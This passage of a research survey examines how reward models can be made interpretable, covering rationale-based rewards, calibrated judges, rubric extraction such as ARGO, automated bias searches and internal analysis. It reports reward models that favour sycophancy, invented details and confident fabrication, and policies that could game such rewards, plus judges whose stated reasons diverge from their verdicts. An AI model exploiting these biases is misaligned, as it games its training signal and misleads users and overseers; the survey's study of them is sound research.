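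Across the whole test, o3-mini agreed with the experts' verdicts about as often as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored only about 0.4 on that measure. This score is hard to judge without knowing how many of one expert's reasons a second expert would give. Two quite different matching models produced nearly identical scores.

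Wang and colleagues call right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". That term usually refers to a model that pretends to share its developers' aims, but a model can produce this result without pretending. For example, a model that has learned that well-labelled responses tend to win would behave like o3-mini.

The team then rewarded reasons as well as verdicts during training. The reward for reasons is the average precision of the model's list:

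$$R_{\text{reasons}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} P_k\, m_k$$

where *n* is the number of expert reasons, m_k is 1 if the model's *k*th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and P_k is the share of the first *k* reasons that match. If an expert gave four reasons and the model's first and third match, the reward is (1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If its fourth and fifth match instead, the reward is (1/4 + 2/5)/4, or 0.16, so the model gains by putting the expert's reasons first. The researchers multiply this figure by 1 if the verdict is right and by 0 if it is wrong.

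| Training | Consistency, general data | Consistency, creative writing | Reasons that only praise one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 23.9% | 17.8% |
| Verdict reward only | 21.1% | 16.8% | 62.0% |
| Verdict and reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% | 0.05% |

Rewarding only the verdict lowered consistency in both areas. The last column shows that after this training, most of the model's reasons praised one response without comparing it with the other, as if they were written to justify a verdict already chosen. The reward for verdicts rose almost equally under both kinds of training, so it did not reveal this decline in the reasons.

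Adding reasons to the reward reversed the decline. It also raised the accuracy of the verdicts on JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult comparisons, from 75.7% to 82.0% for the larger of two models. A policy trained on the resulting rewards scored 69.1% on creative writing, compared with 62.0% for one trained with the verdict-only reward model. The two-point gain on other hard prompts could be due to chance.

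Some of these benefits may come from the extra information in the experts' reasons. The gain in consistency also transferred poorly. On creative writing, which has different prompts and annotators, the final model was barely more consistent than the untrained one.

### Human reasons aren't necessarily the model's reasons

Rationale consistency measures whether a model gives the reasons an expert would give. It doesn't measure faithfulness, which is whether those reasons affected the model's verdict.

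An explanation can even do well on one measure and badly on the other. If labels and emoji led o3-mini to choose response B, then its explanation was faithful, and the score of zero reflects bad judgment. A reward model trained to imitate expert reasons might be just as influenced by emoji but write about character limits instead, which would be harder to detect. To tell the difference, one could add the missing name to response A or shorten its ads, and check whether the verdict changes.

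A reward model's written reasons can be only loosely connected to its verdicts. When the Qwen team rewarded a model only for its reasons, its verdicts stopped following from its own analysis. It had evidently learned to produce the expert's points without using them to decide. Rewarding both makes good reasons and a correct verdict more likely to occur together, but a model can still learn them separately.

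### Rewarding justifications that hold up

Expert explanations are also expensive, and matching one is not a reliable test of whether a model's justification is sound. A model can give a valid reason that the expert missed, or reach the expert's conclusion from a false claim. In October 2026, Sun and colleagues proposed giving each justification three scores based on its own merits, without using a reference explanation.

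A justification's soundness depends on whether the cited evidence supports each claim and whether each conclusion follows from its premises. A conclusion can't score higher than its weakest premise. For coverage, a language model lists the important differences between the responses without seeing the justification. The coverage score reflects how many of those differences the justification addresses with supported claims.

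Decision support tests whether the verdict follows from what the justification establishes. On each criterion, let *d* run from −1, if B is much better, to 1, if A is much better. The justification may establish only a range for *d*, so the method takes the values least favourable to the chosen response:

$$B = \min_{d}\; v\sum_k \omega_k d_k \qquad\qquad S_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1+B}{2}$$

where *v* is 1 if the verdict is A and −1 if it is B, and ω_k is the weight of criterion *k*.

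A justification that omits a criterion supports the verdict less than one that shows a tie on it. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.6 and clarity 0.4, and a justification shows that A is more accurate, with *d* at least 0.5, but doesn't mention clarity. Since *d* for clarity could be as low as −1, the worst case is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1, or −0.1, and the justification doesn't establish that A is better. If it had also shown that the two were equally clear, the worst case would be 0.3 and the verdict would follow.

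The overall quality is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, so one low score reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.43, while their average is 0.63.

The researchers collected eight judgments of each pair of responses. When all eight verdicts were right, they paired the best justification with the worst and trained the model to prefer the best. About 3,000 of the 8,000 training pairs were of this kind. Because both verdicts in such a pair are the same, these pairs directly train the model to write better justifications, which a reward based only on the verdict does not do.

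An eight-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 64.1% on two benchmarks, against 60.9% when training on the same data rewarded only verdicts. Its justifications also contained fewer unsupported claims. The share of comparisons judged correctly in both response orders was up to 14.8 points higher for the trained models than for the untrained ones. This is some evidence about what influences the verdicts, since a sound justification would never cite response order. But the comparison is with untrained models, so training on verdicts alone may account for part of the gain.

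The method still doesn't test faithfulness. A model could choose the longer response because of its length and then write a sound, complete case for it. A reader could still use that case to check whether the response deserved to win, though this helps least when the two responses are close in quality and a good case exists for either. The scores also depend on language models to extract the claims, check the evidence and list the important differences, which adds more opaque judgments.

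### A calibrated number instead of a critique

Writing long analyses slows training, because every response needs a reward. In November 2026, Agnihotri and Kapoor of FuturixAI proposed dropping the written analysis and making the score more meaningful. Their judge reads a mathematics problem and a response, and returns the probability that the final answer is correct.

A probability is calibrated if it matches the actual frequency. Of the answers that receive 0.8, about 80% should be correct. The researchers ask the question with the options in both orders, average the two probabilities and correct the result with

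$$r = \sigma\bigl(a\cdot\text{logit}(p) + b\bigr)$$

where *p* is the average, logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)), and σ converts the result back to a probability. They fitted *a* and *b* to 1,024 answers known to be right or wrong. With invented values of *a* = 1 and *b* = −1, a raw probability of 0.80 becomes 0.60.

Such a number is meaningful on its own, unlike a Bradley-Terry score. An ordinary reward model's scores, converted directly into probabilities, averaged 0.90 on a set of answers, though only 47% of those answers were right.

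They then trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with several rewards. Its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with the calibrated judge and to 76.9% with the answer key. Random rewards had almost no effect. During training, the judge's calibration error, the average gap between its probabilities and the actual success rate, was 0.074. A judge that used the same underlying model but answered in the usual way had an error of 0.141.

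The judge was less reliable on problems that the policy mostly failed, where it gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. Only 74% of the programs it scored above 0.9 worked.

Calibration shows how much to trust a reward but not why the response received it. It is easy to check, since anyone who has the correct answers can count how many responses were right at each probability. This check works only for responses that can be right or wrong. The reward for a condolence letter could at most be calibrated to the share of people who would prefer that letter.

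The same judge can give a very short reason by naming the first incorrect step in a solution. The researchers tested this by having the policy restart 800 failed solutions from just before the named step and from just after it. The policy recovered 13.3% of the time from before the step and 6.9% of the time from after it, but there was no such drop around a randomly chosen step, so the judge was often pointing to real errors. The test doesn't show that these errors determined the probability the judge gave for the final answer, which came from a separate question. But a claim that step 4 is wrong is much easier to test than a page of analysis.

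### Learning to write the rubric

DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 write their criteria after seeing the responses, so they can choose criteria that suit the response they already favour. A separate model that writes the rubric from the prompt alone can't do this. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained such a model on preference data, which offers a way to use people's unstated judgment while still producing written criteria.

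To make the training examples, the researchers showed a language model a prompt, the responses and people's preferences, and asked it for a rubric, a set of criteria that explained the difference. The same model then judged the responses with the rubric, and the researchers kept the rubric only if the model's judgment matched people's preference. They used these examples to train one model to write a rubric from the prompt alone and another to judge responses with it. The eight-billion-parameter version averaged 70.1% across a range of benchmarks, compared with 61.7% for an RM-R1 model of similar size.

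Passing the filter doesn't show that a rubric gives people's real reasons, or even that the judge used it. If the judge would pick the preferred response in 70% of pairs while ignoring the rubric, then 70% of irrelevant rubrics would pass too.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, go further and train the rubric writer and the judge in turn. The writer receives a reward of 1 if the judge, using the writer's rubric, picks the response people preferred, and 0 otherwise. The judge is rewarded for the right verdict and for following a format in which it addresses every criterion. This raised average accuracy on reward-model benchmarks by 4.7%. The researchers call the rubric a "latent action", a step that doesn't appear in the data and that the system learns because it helps to predict the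 labels.

People can read these criteria and object to them, which is an advantage over a bare score. A rubric learned from the annotators who favoured responses with a US suicide hotline number might include "gives a US crisis number", and a reader would see the problem at once. But "offers concrete, immediate support" might predict the same choices equally well. The writer would be rewarded for either criterion, and the second would probably pass a review even if the judge applied it mainly by looking for the phone number.

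When the two models are trained together, the writer could also learn phrases that work for the judge but mean something different to a person, because it is rewarded when that one judge succeeds. Giving the same rubrics to another grader, or to people, would show whether they reach the same verdicts.

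## What can be learned about a reward model from its scores alone?

An ordinary learned reward model outputs scores without reasons, but it can score any response. Researchers can therefore choose responses, collect their scores and look for a pattern without reading the model's weights or activations. Some methods produce a list of high-scoring and low-scoring answers, and others produce a full rubric. If the rubric is right, it would make a learned reward about as readable as a rule-based one.

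### Scoring every one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had each of ten open reward models score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the units in which language models read and write, and they include words, parts of words, emoji and fragments of code. Models built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000 of them, and models built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000. Ranking every one-token answer is feasible, but there are tens of billions of possible two-token answers.

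The rankings differed a lot between models. One small Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "love" and "wonder", and its lowest mostly to slurs and words for violence. A Llama-based model from the same developer ranked "freedom" first and scraps of code near the bottom, and gave "homosexuals" the second-lowest score in the whole vocabulary.

A group of people is an odd answer to a question about the greatest thing ever, so a low score proves little by itself. If a reward model associates the group with something bad, though, it should score the word higher as an answer to the opposite question. "Jews" was among the lowest-scoring short answers for both the greatest and the worst thing ever. (This search covered two- and three-token answers for one model, and it used the model's gradients as well as its scores.) Christian and colleagues suspect that words for minority groups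 appear often in the responses that raters reject as harmful, so reward models learn to penalise the words themselves.

They also compared the models with people, using data from EloEverything, a website where about 12,500 visitors had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. Judging by the average rank correlations, a model ordered roughly 65% of pairs as the visitors did, while two models ordered roughly 78% the same way. Visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd of some 7,500 items, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. The visitors weren't a representative sample and they saw pictures, but that probably doesn't explain a gap of more than 6,000 places.

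Scores also depend on how the question is framed. When models scored answers to a question about the best thing, scores rose steeply from mildly positive to very positive words but varied less between mildly and very negative ones. When the question was about the worst thing, the pattern reversed on average, though only five of the ten models showed this reversal. Some evasive answers, such as "depends", scored well under both framings. Raters usually pick the better of two responses, and Christian and colleagues worry that this leaves reward models poor at distinguishing bad responses from terrible ones. The evidence so far comes only from very short answers.

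Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, the effect remained in two of the ten models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". How common a word is should have little to do with its merit as an answer, but it matters a great deal when a model is first trained to predict text. This suggested that the earlier training had influenced the rewards.

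### Preferences that aren't in the preference data

Every reward model starts as a language model trained on ordinary text, called its base model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested how much a reward model retains from its base model. They used two groups of words compiled by psychologists: agency words, which concern individual achievement (such as "success" and "freedom"), and communion words, which concern relationships (such as "love" and "family"). On questions about the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On average, the ten top-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models.

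The base models already differed in this way. To compare two of them, the researchers gave every token a score:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that Gemma and Llama, respectively, assign to the token as an answer. The difference in logarithms is positive if Llama is more likely to give that answer. The factor in front is the average of the two probabilities, and it stops tokens that neither model would ever write from dominating the list. Suppose Gemma gives "Love" a probability of 0.5 and Llama gives it 0.1. The score is then 0.3 × ln(0.2), or −0.48. In the real comparison of two small models, "Freedom" had the highest score of about 85,500 tokens, and "Love" had the second-lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller versions.

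The best evidence comes from two reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, that the researchers trained with the same settings on the same set of about 77,000 comparisons. The gap between them was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. With another dataset, roughly 100,000 comparisons removed most of the difference. Reward models built on Qwen, a third model family, still differed from both after that many comparisons.

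Inspecting the preference data would not reveal this, because both reward models learned from the same data. Each comparison indicates which of two responses should score higher, but not how to score the many responses that nobody compared. For those, the reward model relies on what it learned from ordinary text. Someone could read all 77,000 records and still not be able to predict which model would favour "freedom" and which "love", but they could find out by having both models score the same list of words.

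However, a policy normally writes responses much longer than a single word, and it is unclear how far these differences carry over to a policy trained on the scores.

### Searching for a rubric that reproduces the scores

In March 2026, Sodhi and colleagues at OpenAI described a way to extract a whole rubric from a reward model. Their method, called Automated Rubric Grader Optimization (ARGO), searches for a rubric that leads a grader to the same preferences as the reward model. The grader, which reasons before it answers, stays fixed, and only the rubric in its prompt changes. The goal is

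$$\min_{c}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\,p\,\ln\frac{p}{q_c}+(1-p)\,\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q_c}\right]$$

Here *c* is a rubric, *p* is the reward model's probability that the first of two responses is better, and q_c is the same probability from the grader using that rubric. 𝔼 is the average over many comparisons. The expression in brackets, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far q_c is from *p*. If the reward model gives the first response a 73% chance of being better, the divergence is 0 when the grader also gives 73%, 0.11 when it gives 50%, and 0.65 when it gives 20%. A good rubric therefore has to reproduce both which response won and how clear-cut each choice was.

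Another language model writes the rubrics and learns through reinforcement learning. Each round has four steps:

1. The writer produces a batch of candidate rubrics, each with criteria, descriptions and a scoring scheme.
2. The grader applies each rubric to a set of comparisons, and the rubric's score is its agreement with the reward model.
3. The training algorithm makes the writer more likely to produce rubrics like the high-scoring ones.
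4. The system reviews the latest attempts and rewrites the writer's prompt to reflect what worked.

OpenAI applied this to two reward models, each trained on the preferences of a different group of people. Population A resembled ordinary ChatGPT users, and Population B consisted of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better.

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| First criteria listed | Relevance, then usable output such as code or lists | Exactly the answer requested, then accuracy |
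| Rewarded | Accepting the user's premise; a confident tone that confirms the user's view | Direct answers; refusals of under 60 words; a well-aimed question when something is unclear |
| Penalised | Excessive caution; refusing to guess | Menus of options; invented details; false claims to have acted, such as "email sent" |

Population A's rubric rewards concrete output even with "minor inaccuracies" and lists accuracy fourth. Sodhi and colleagues warn that a policy trained on this reward could learn to confidently produce whatever people request while making more things up. They also see mild sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. But the two populations rated different prompts and responses, so the rubrics may differ for reasons other than taste.

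Another reward model was trained on people's judgments of which web pages looked better. The rubric extracted from it gave the most weight to content, layout and typography, and less to whether the page worked. In one comparison, the page with the stronger layout scored higher even though its buttons were broken. This is unsurprising given the model's training, but a developer who used it as a general measure of quality would be training a policy to build attractive pages that don't work. The rubric shows that the developer needs to test functionality separately.

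ARGO's rubrics became less explicit as they improved. Early rubrics for population B had hard limits, such as a maximum overall score of 3 for a response with an invented citation. Later ones used percentage weights, for example 30% for fulfilling the task and 20% for accuracy. The last and most accurate ones dropped most of the limits and weights and left the grader to balance the criteria. As with the single overall ratings that Gunjal and colleagues tested, the results improved, but a reader can no longer see how the grader weighs one criterion against another.

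### What 76% agreement leaves unexplained

On comparisons kept out of training, the grader using population A's rubrics eventually agreed with the reward model about 76% of the time. This should be compared with a capable grader that has no rubric, not with the 50% expected from guessing. Such a grader would also agree with the reward model fairly often, because both tend to favour relevant and correct responses. Sodhi and colleagues don't report how often. If it were 70%, the rubric would have added only about six points.

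*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024), which describes an older method, shows why this baseline matters. It extracted written principles from preference data instead of from a reward model. A language model proposed principles that might explain each comparison. The researchers then merged similar ones, tested how many choices each principle predicted correctly, and kept the best. On AlpacaEval, a set of human preferences between chatbot responses, GPT-4o agreed with people about as often without the principles as with them, so the agreement rate could not be used to tell whether the principles were accurate or useless. The researchers then reversed every preference, which made GPT-4o's own judgment a bad guide. It agreed with the reversed preferences 27% of the time without principles and 66% with newly extracted ones, so the principles clearly affected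 its choices.

The results on reversed preferences also show how much accuracy depends on the grader. With the same principles that worked for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance. Claude models did better but lost some accuracy. An extracted rubric also needs a grader to apply it, and ARGO tunes its rubrics to a particular one. As with the rubric writers trained alongside a judge, a criterion like "naturalness" may work only because of how that grader interprets it.

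Some of the 24% disagreement is probably trivial. If the reward model gives a response a 51% chance of winning and the grader gives it 49%, they pick different winners, though their estimates are close. The rest could include preferences that would look strange if written into a rubric.

One such preference is for responses by particular language models. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained copies of a small reward model on 25 different subsets of the same data, so they could compare how well it predicted each human choice with and without that choice in its training data. In a dataset with responses from 21 language models, the strongest predictor of the reward model's performance was which models had written the two responses. It had learned to associate the styles of certain models with approval, and it did much worse on comparisons outside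 its training data where people had rejected a response from a usually popular model. A language model that writes rubrics is unlikely to propose "sounds like model X" as a criterion. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five strong reward models and also report biases towards model-specific styles, besides the better-known biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence.

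Other preferences apply only to certain topics. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) studied Skywork-V2-8B, which led a prominent leaderboard of reward models at the time. Turning a response into a list raised its score by only 0.02 points on average across a broad mix of prompts, but by 2.3 points when users asked for a how-to guide. ARGO produces one rubric for a whole domain, and Sodhi and colleagues acknowledge that this can be too coarse.

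An average of 76% understates how much these gaps matter during training, because the policy may move towards responses that are unlike any in the test set and have some feature that the reward model overvalues and the rubric omits.

### Explanations learned from edited responses

Comparing existing responses can't separate the effects of features that usually occur together. If longer responses also tend to be more accurate, a rubric based on accuracy may predict the scores of a reward model that responds only to length. Editing one feature at a time is a better test, as it was for graders' rationales.

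Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy searched for biases this way. They define the strength of a preference for an attribute A as the average change in reward when A is present:

$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(x, y_{A=1}) - R(x, y_{A=0})\right]$$

where *x* is the prompt and the two versions of response *y* should differ only in whether they have the attribute. They call the attribute a bias if it raises the reward but Claude Sonnet 4.5, comparing the same two versions, usually favours the one without it. A language model proposes attributes after seeing some responses and their scores, other models edit the responses, and the most promising attributes become the starting point for new variations.

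This procedure found a bias that people would be unlikely to guess in advance. Skywork-V2-8B gave higher scores to answers about politics when they had three spaces between words. Starting from a typo in one of the sampled responses, the language model generated spelling errors as a possible attribute, then repeated words, then extra spaces, and finally triple spaces.

The procedure also found a preference for quotations attributed to named officials when users asked about events that had never happened. The researchers suspected a broader preference and tested invented details in general. Adding them raised the score by 2.5 points, although Claude favoured the edited version only 16% of the time. Wang and colleagues use this case to warn that a description that passes the test can still be only a special case of the real preference, or something that tends to accompany it.

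Repeating such a search for every pair of responses takes a lot of computation. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) trains a language model to do it in one step. The model takes a prompt and two responses and outputs a possible reason one scored higher, for example that it "directly answers the question before providing additional context". The researchers first trained the model to imitate explanations by GPT-4o. They then sampled several explanations for each pair and tested them by editing both responses. If an explanation is right, adding the named behavior to the lower-scoring response should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower that one's. Further training made the model more likely to produce explanations that passed both tests than ones that didn't.

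The table shows how many explanations passed both tests on new pairs. The ranges cover three versions of the explainer.

| Reward model | GPT-4o | Explainer before feedback | Explainer after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 36% | 32–33% | 44–48% |
| Skywork 1.7B | 35% | 25–28% | 38–41% |
| RM-Mistral | 38% | 36–40% | 43–45% |

Feedback from the reward model clearly helped, but more than half of the explanations still failed at least one of the two tests. The tests are quite easy to pass, because any change in the right direction counts, however small. If edits moved scores up or down at random, about a quarter of explanations would pass both. The true rate for irrelevant edits could be higher, since a response picked for its high score may lose points from almost any change. He et al. tried random edits to check the quality of their rewriting, but don't report how often those edits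 would have passed the tests.

An edit can also change more than intended. For a prompt about why cattle can fly, the lower-scoring response gave a muddled account that mentioned wings before denying that cattle can fly. To make it answer directly, the editor added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. The added sentence put the answer first, but it also made a confused answer clear. The other edit, which moved the answer from the beginning to the end of the higher-scoring response, is better evidence because it changed little else. The score fell from 7.1 to 5.8.

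### Checking an extracted explanation

The most direct way to check the method is to plant a known preference and see whether the method finds it. Findeis and colleagues generated comparisons from three simple rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, and the extracted principles often closely matched the rules. Wang and colleagues planted preferences for features such as lists and opening words like "Sure". Even when the preference was weak, the first step of their search often suggested the right attribute. It did worse when almost all or almost none of the sampled responses had the feature, because then there was little to compare. These planted preferences are all easy to put into words, so a method that recovers them could still miss one that is harder to describe, such as a preference for one language model's style.

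An explanation of a real reward model should predict the model's scores on responses written to test that explanation. Population A's rubric implies that a usable list with a small error should often beat an accurate but abstract answer. One could write such pairs, similar in length and tone, and score them. Correct predictions on these pairs would be stronger evidence than agreement on existing pairs, where many different rubrics would pick the same winners. Findeis and colleagues point out that several sets of principles may fit the same preferences equally well. If two extractions produce different rubrics, the most informative pairs to score are those on which the rubrics disagree.

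Researchers can also test an explanation by acting on it. He and colleagues used their explainer to identify likely biases, such as padding and needlessly polished wording. They added these features to responses that people had rejected, then trained the reward models to keep scoring the altered responses below the responses people preferred. On a benchmark of reward hacking, FsfairX's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 77.8%, compared with 74.8% after training on the same amount of ordinary preference data. For the Skywork model, the advantage over ordinary data was only 0.4 points. A similar test for ARGO would delete an unwanted criterion, train a policy with the edited rubric and check whether the unwanted behavior disappears. Sodhi and colleagues say it is still unclear how reliably this would work.

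All these checks are better at confirming a preference than at ruling one out. Anyone who suspects that triple spaces raise the score can test this by editing a few hundred responses. But Wang and colleagues' search produced candidate biases for only 7 of its 20 topics, and the scores can't show whether the reward model has no biases on the other 13 or the search missed them.

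## Can the inside of a reward model be read?

Anyone with a learned reward model's weights can follow the calculation behind each score. Researchers first developed tools for this on ordinary language models, which output a probability for each of tens of thousands of tokens. A reward model's output is simpler because it is a single number, computed in the last step as a weighted sum.

### Splitting a score into parts

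A language model processes text in layers. Each layer has two components: an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which transforms the information at each token. Every component reads a running list of numbers and adds its own output to it. At the end of the response, the reward model multiplies each number in the final list by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

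$$r = w \cdot h + b = w \cdot h_0 + \sum_k w \cdot c_k + b$$

Here *h* is the final list, *w* holds the weights, *b* is a constant, *h*₀ is the list before the first layer, and c_k is what component *k* added. Because the list is a sum, the score splits exactly into one contribution per component. (The model also rescales the list before the last step, but this multiplies all of a response's contributions by the same factor.) Nadaf (2026) builds every tool in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models, around this split.

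Suppose the list has only two numbers, with weights 2 and −1, and the model has three components. This example leaves out the starting list and the constant.

| Component | Output for A | Contribution to A | Output for B | Contribution to B | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.6 | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | (0.3, −0.4) | 1.0 | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | (1.0, 0.1) | 1.9 | (0.2, 0.0) | 0.4 | 1.5 |
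| Total | (1.7, −0.1) | 3.5 | (0.9, 0.3) | 1.5 | 2.0 |

Component 3 contributes 2 × 1.0 − 0.1 = 1.9 to response A and accounts for 1.5 of the 2.0 points by which A wins. The table resembles the one for the two refusals under OpenAI's rules, except that its rows have no meaningful names. The arithmetic would be the same whether component 3 detected that A is more accurate or merely that A is longer.

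### Contribution and cause

The split also doesn't show what would happen if a component's output changed, because later components use the output of earlier ones. Suppose we run the model on A again but replace component 1's output with the output it gave for B. This directly removes only 0.1 of the 2.0-point gap. But if component 3 depended on component 1, it may now give the output it gave for B, which would remove another 1.5. The swap would then remove 1.6 points in total, even though component 1 contributed least to the gap. Researchers call this kind of swap activation patching, and they call the split in the table attribution.

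Nadaf applied both to two reward models built on Llama 3, using about 695 pairs of responses for each. Skywork's model gives a single score, while ArmoRM scores 19 named objectives and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. Measured by attribution, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs in each of three categories (helpfulness, safety and correctness). In the Skywork model, the gap between the two responses' scores typically reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the network.

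Patching every component takes about half an hour per pair, so Nadaf compared the two methods on only one pair per category. Across the 64 components, the average rank correlation between contribution and patching effect was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last MLP had the largest contribution, 5.6, but almost no patching effect. The first MLP had the largest patching effect, 30.3.

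Nadaf's explanation is that the network is redundant, so other components compensate when a late one changes. That can't explain the result for the last MLP, because its output goes straight into the final sum and nothing after it could compensate. Swapping it should change the score by about its part of the gap. Perhaps the 5.6 is its contribution to one response's score and not to the gap, or perhaps the swap didn't line up the ends of the two responses. The 30.3 is odd too, since the average gap on helpfulness pairs was 6.4. A swap with that large an effect probably disrupted the model's processing of the text altogether.

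A much larger comparison, Mukherjee and Sitaram's *Opening LLM Judges* (2026), found weak agreement between the methods. In tests of 41 graders and five reward models, the correlations were 0.31 and 0.32. In the graders, 82% of the traced effect passed through later components, where attribution can't detect it. An earlier version of the test gave 0.97 for reward models, but a check with random components showed that this figure was an artefact. The contributions in a chart can therefore add up perfectly and still be a poor guide to which components matter.

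### Finding a direction and removing it

Components don't correspond to ideas such as accuracy or politeness, so researchers also look for directions, which are patterns across the whole list of numbers. Fein and colleagues found a direction for hedging by giving reward models the same answers with and without the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They averaged the final lists for each version and subtracted one average from the other. If *p* is this difference, scaled to length 1, they remove it from a response's list with

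$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

which lowers the score by exactly (p·h)(w·p). One can therefore calculate how much of any response's score came from this direction.

Before the correction, the five reward models preferred wrong answers stated directly to the same wrong answers when hedged. Their accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer was hedged. Removing the direction reduced both problems, and the models still preferred direct answers on questions where they had ranked the answers correctly. Average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. This is good evidence that the direction is named correctly, since removing it changed the behavior it was named after and little else. Directions for length and answer position also worked fairly well.

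Sycophancy was harder to remove. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models scored it above the right one 24% to 63% of the time, even though they had ranked the right answer first without the suggestion. Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce this by removing a direction for agreement without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. They considered both sycophancy and preferences for particular models' writing styles too entangled with useful signals to fix this simply.

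Their results on stated confidence show that the same method can find directions that are harmful in one model and useful in another. They measured how well a reward model's preference for the label "high", "medium" or "low" confidence correlated with whether the answer was correct. Removing the confidence directions completely raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Qwen-based model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in a Llama-based one. Apparently, the directions carried a tendency to reward confidence regardless of correctness in the Qwen-based model, while in the Llama-based one they also carried information about whether the answer was correct.

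The names of Nadaf's directions are more doubtful. In the Skywork model, adding any of six directions to the list raised the score, including "confidence" and "hedging", which should be opposites. The six probably share something that their names don't reflect. "Agreement" raised the score most, although the same model strongly penalised sycophantic responses in a separate test. That test used only two pairs, so it is hard to say which result is misleading.

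### Features that GPT-4o can name

To find a direction this way, one must already know what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding directions without that knowledge. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the reward model's internal numbers from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one idea that a person can name.

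In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features on two small reward models that had learned from safety data. They looked for features that were much more active in the responses people chose than in those they rejected, or the reverse. GPT-4o then read passages that activated each of these features and rated the feature's relevance to safety from 1 to 5. On a random sample of 500 features, it gave the same rating as human annotators more than 80% of the time.

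The researchers kept 32 features with the top rating and used them to score the training pairs. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores and retraining the smaller reward model raised its safety score from 92.3 to 94.2, compared with 93.0 for removing pairs at random. Reversing the labels on a few of the highest-scoring pairs reduced safety far more than reversing random ones, but barely changed performance on general chat. These results show that the 32 features track safety as a group.

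The description of a single feature can still be wrong. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. Yet the feature's published score implies that it was at least 3.9 times as active in the responses people preferred on safety grounds as in the ones they rejected. Taken literally, the description suggests that people preferred responses that promoted harm. More likely, the feature responds to any discussion of harm, including a refusal that explains what is wrong with a request. The description correctly links the feature to safety, but someone relying on it would misunderstand which responses the reward model scores highly.

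### Building the factors into the reward

A related project made such features the actual terms of the score. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, cut a language model off halfway through, inserted a sparse autoencoder and computed the reward as

$$r = \sum_i z_i\, w_i$$

where z_i is how active feature *i* is and w_i is its learned weight. The largest version has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response. It scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, against 71.8 for a conventional reward model from Skywork, so making the reward a sum of features did not cost accuracy.

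These scores come with something close to a rubric, because each active feature has a weight and can have a name. But GPT-4o named the features afterwards from passages that activated them, whereas a rubric's criteria are written in advance. Some of the published examples don't fit the names.

| Feature's name | Effect on score | One passage that activated it |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | Raises | Advice on writing reusable code |
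| Ethical considerations | Raises | "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." |
| Derogatory and offensive | Lowers | A joke about an American, a Brit and a German in a bar |
| Harmful actions and advice | Lowers | Advice to delete evidence of hacking |

The second passage is a polite ending with no ethical content, although GPT-4o reported no clear exceptions to the theme. If this feature responds partly to polite endings, a policy could earn reward for "ethical considerations" by ending every response with an offer of further help.

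Zhang and colleagues tested one safety feature by changing its weight. Scores rose for safe responses to safety prompts and hardly changed for everything else, including unsafe responses to the same prompts. So developers can adjust this feature with little effect on other scores. But the researchers had picked it because it was more active in safe responses, and a feature that detected the words "I'm sorry, but I can't" might well produce the same result.

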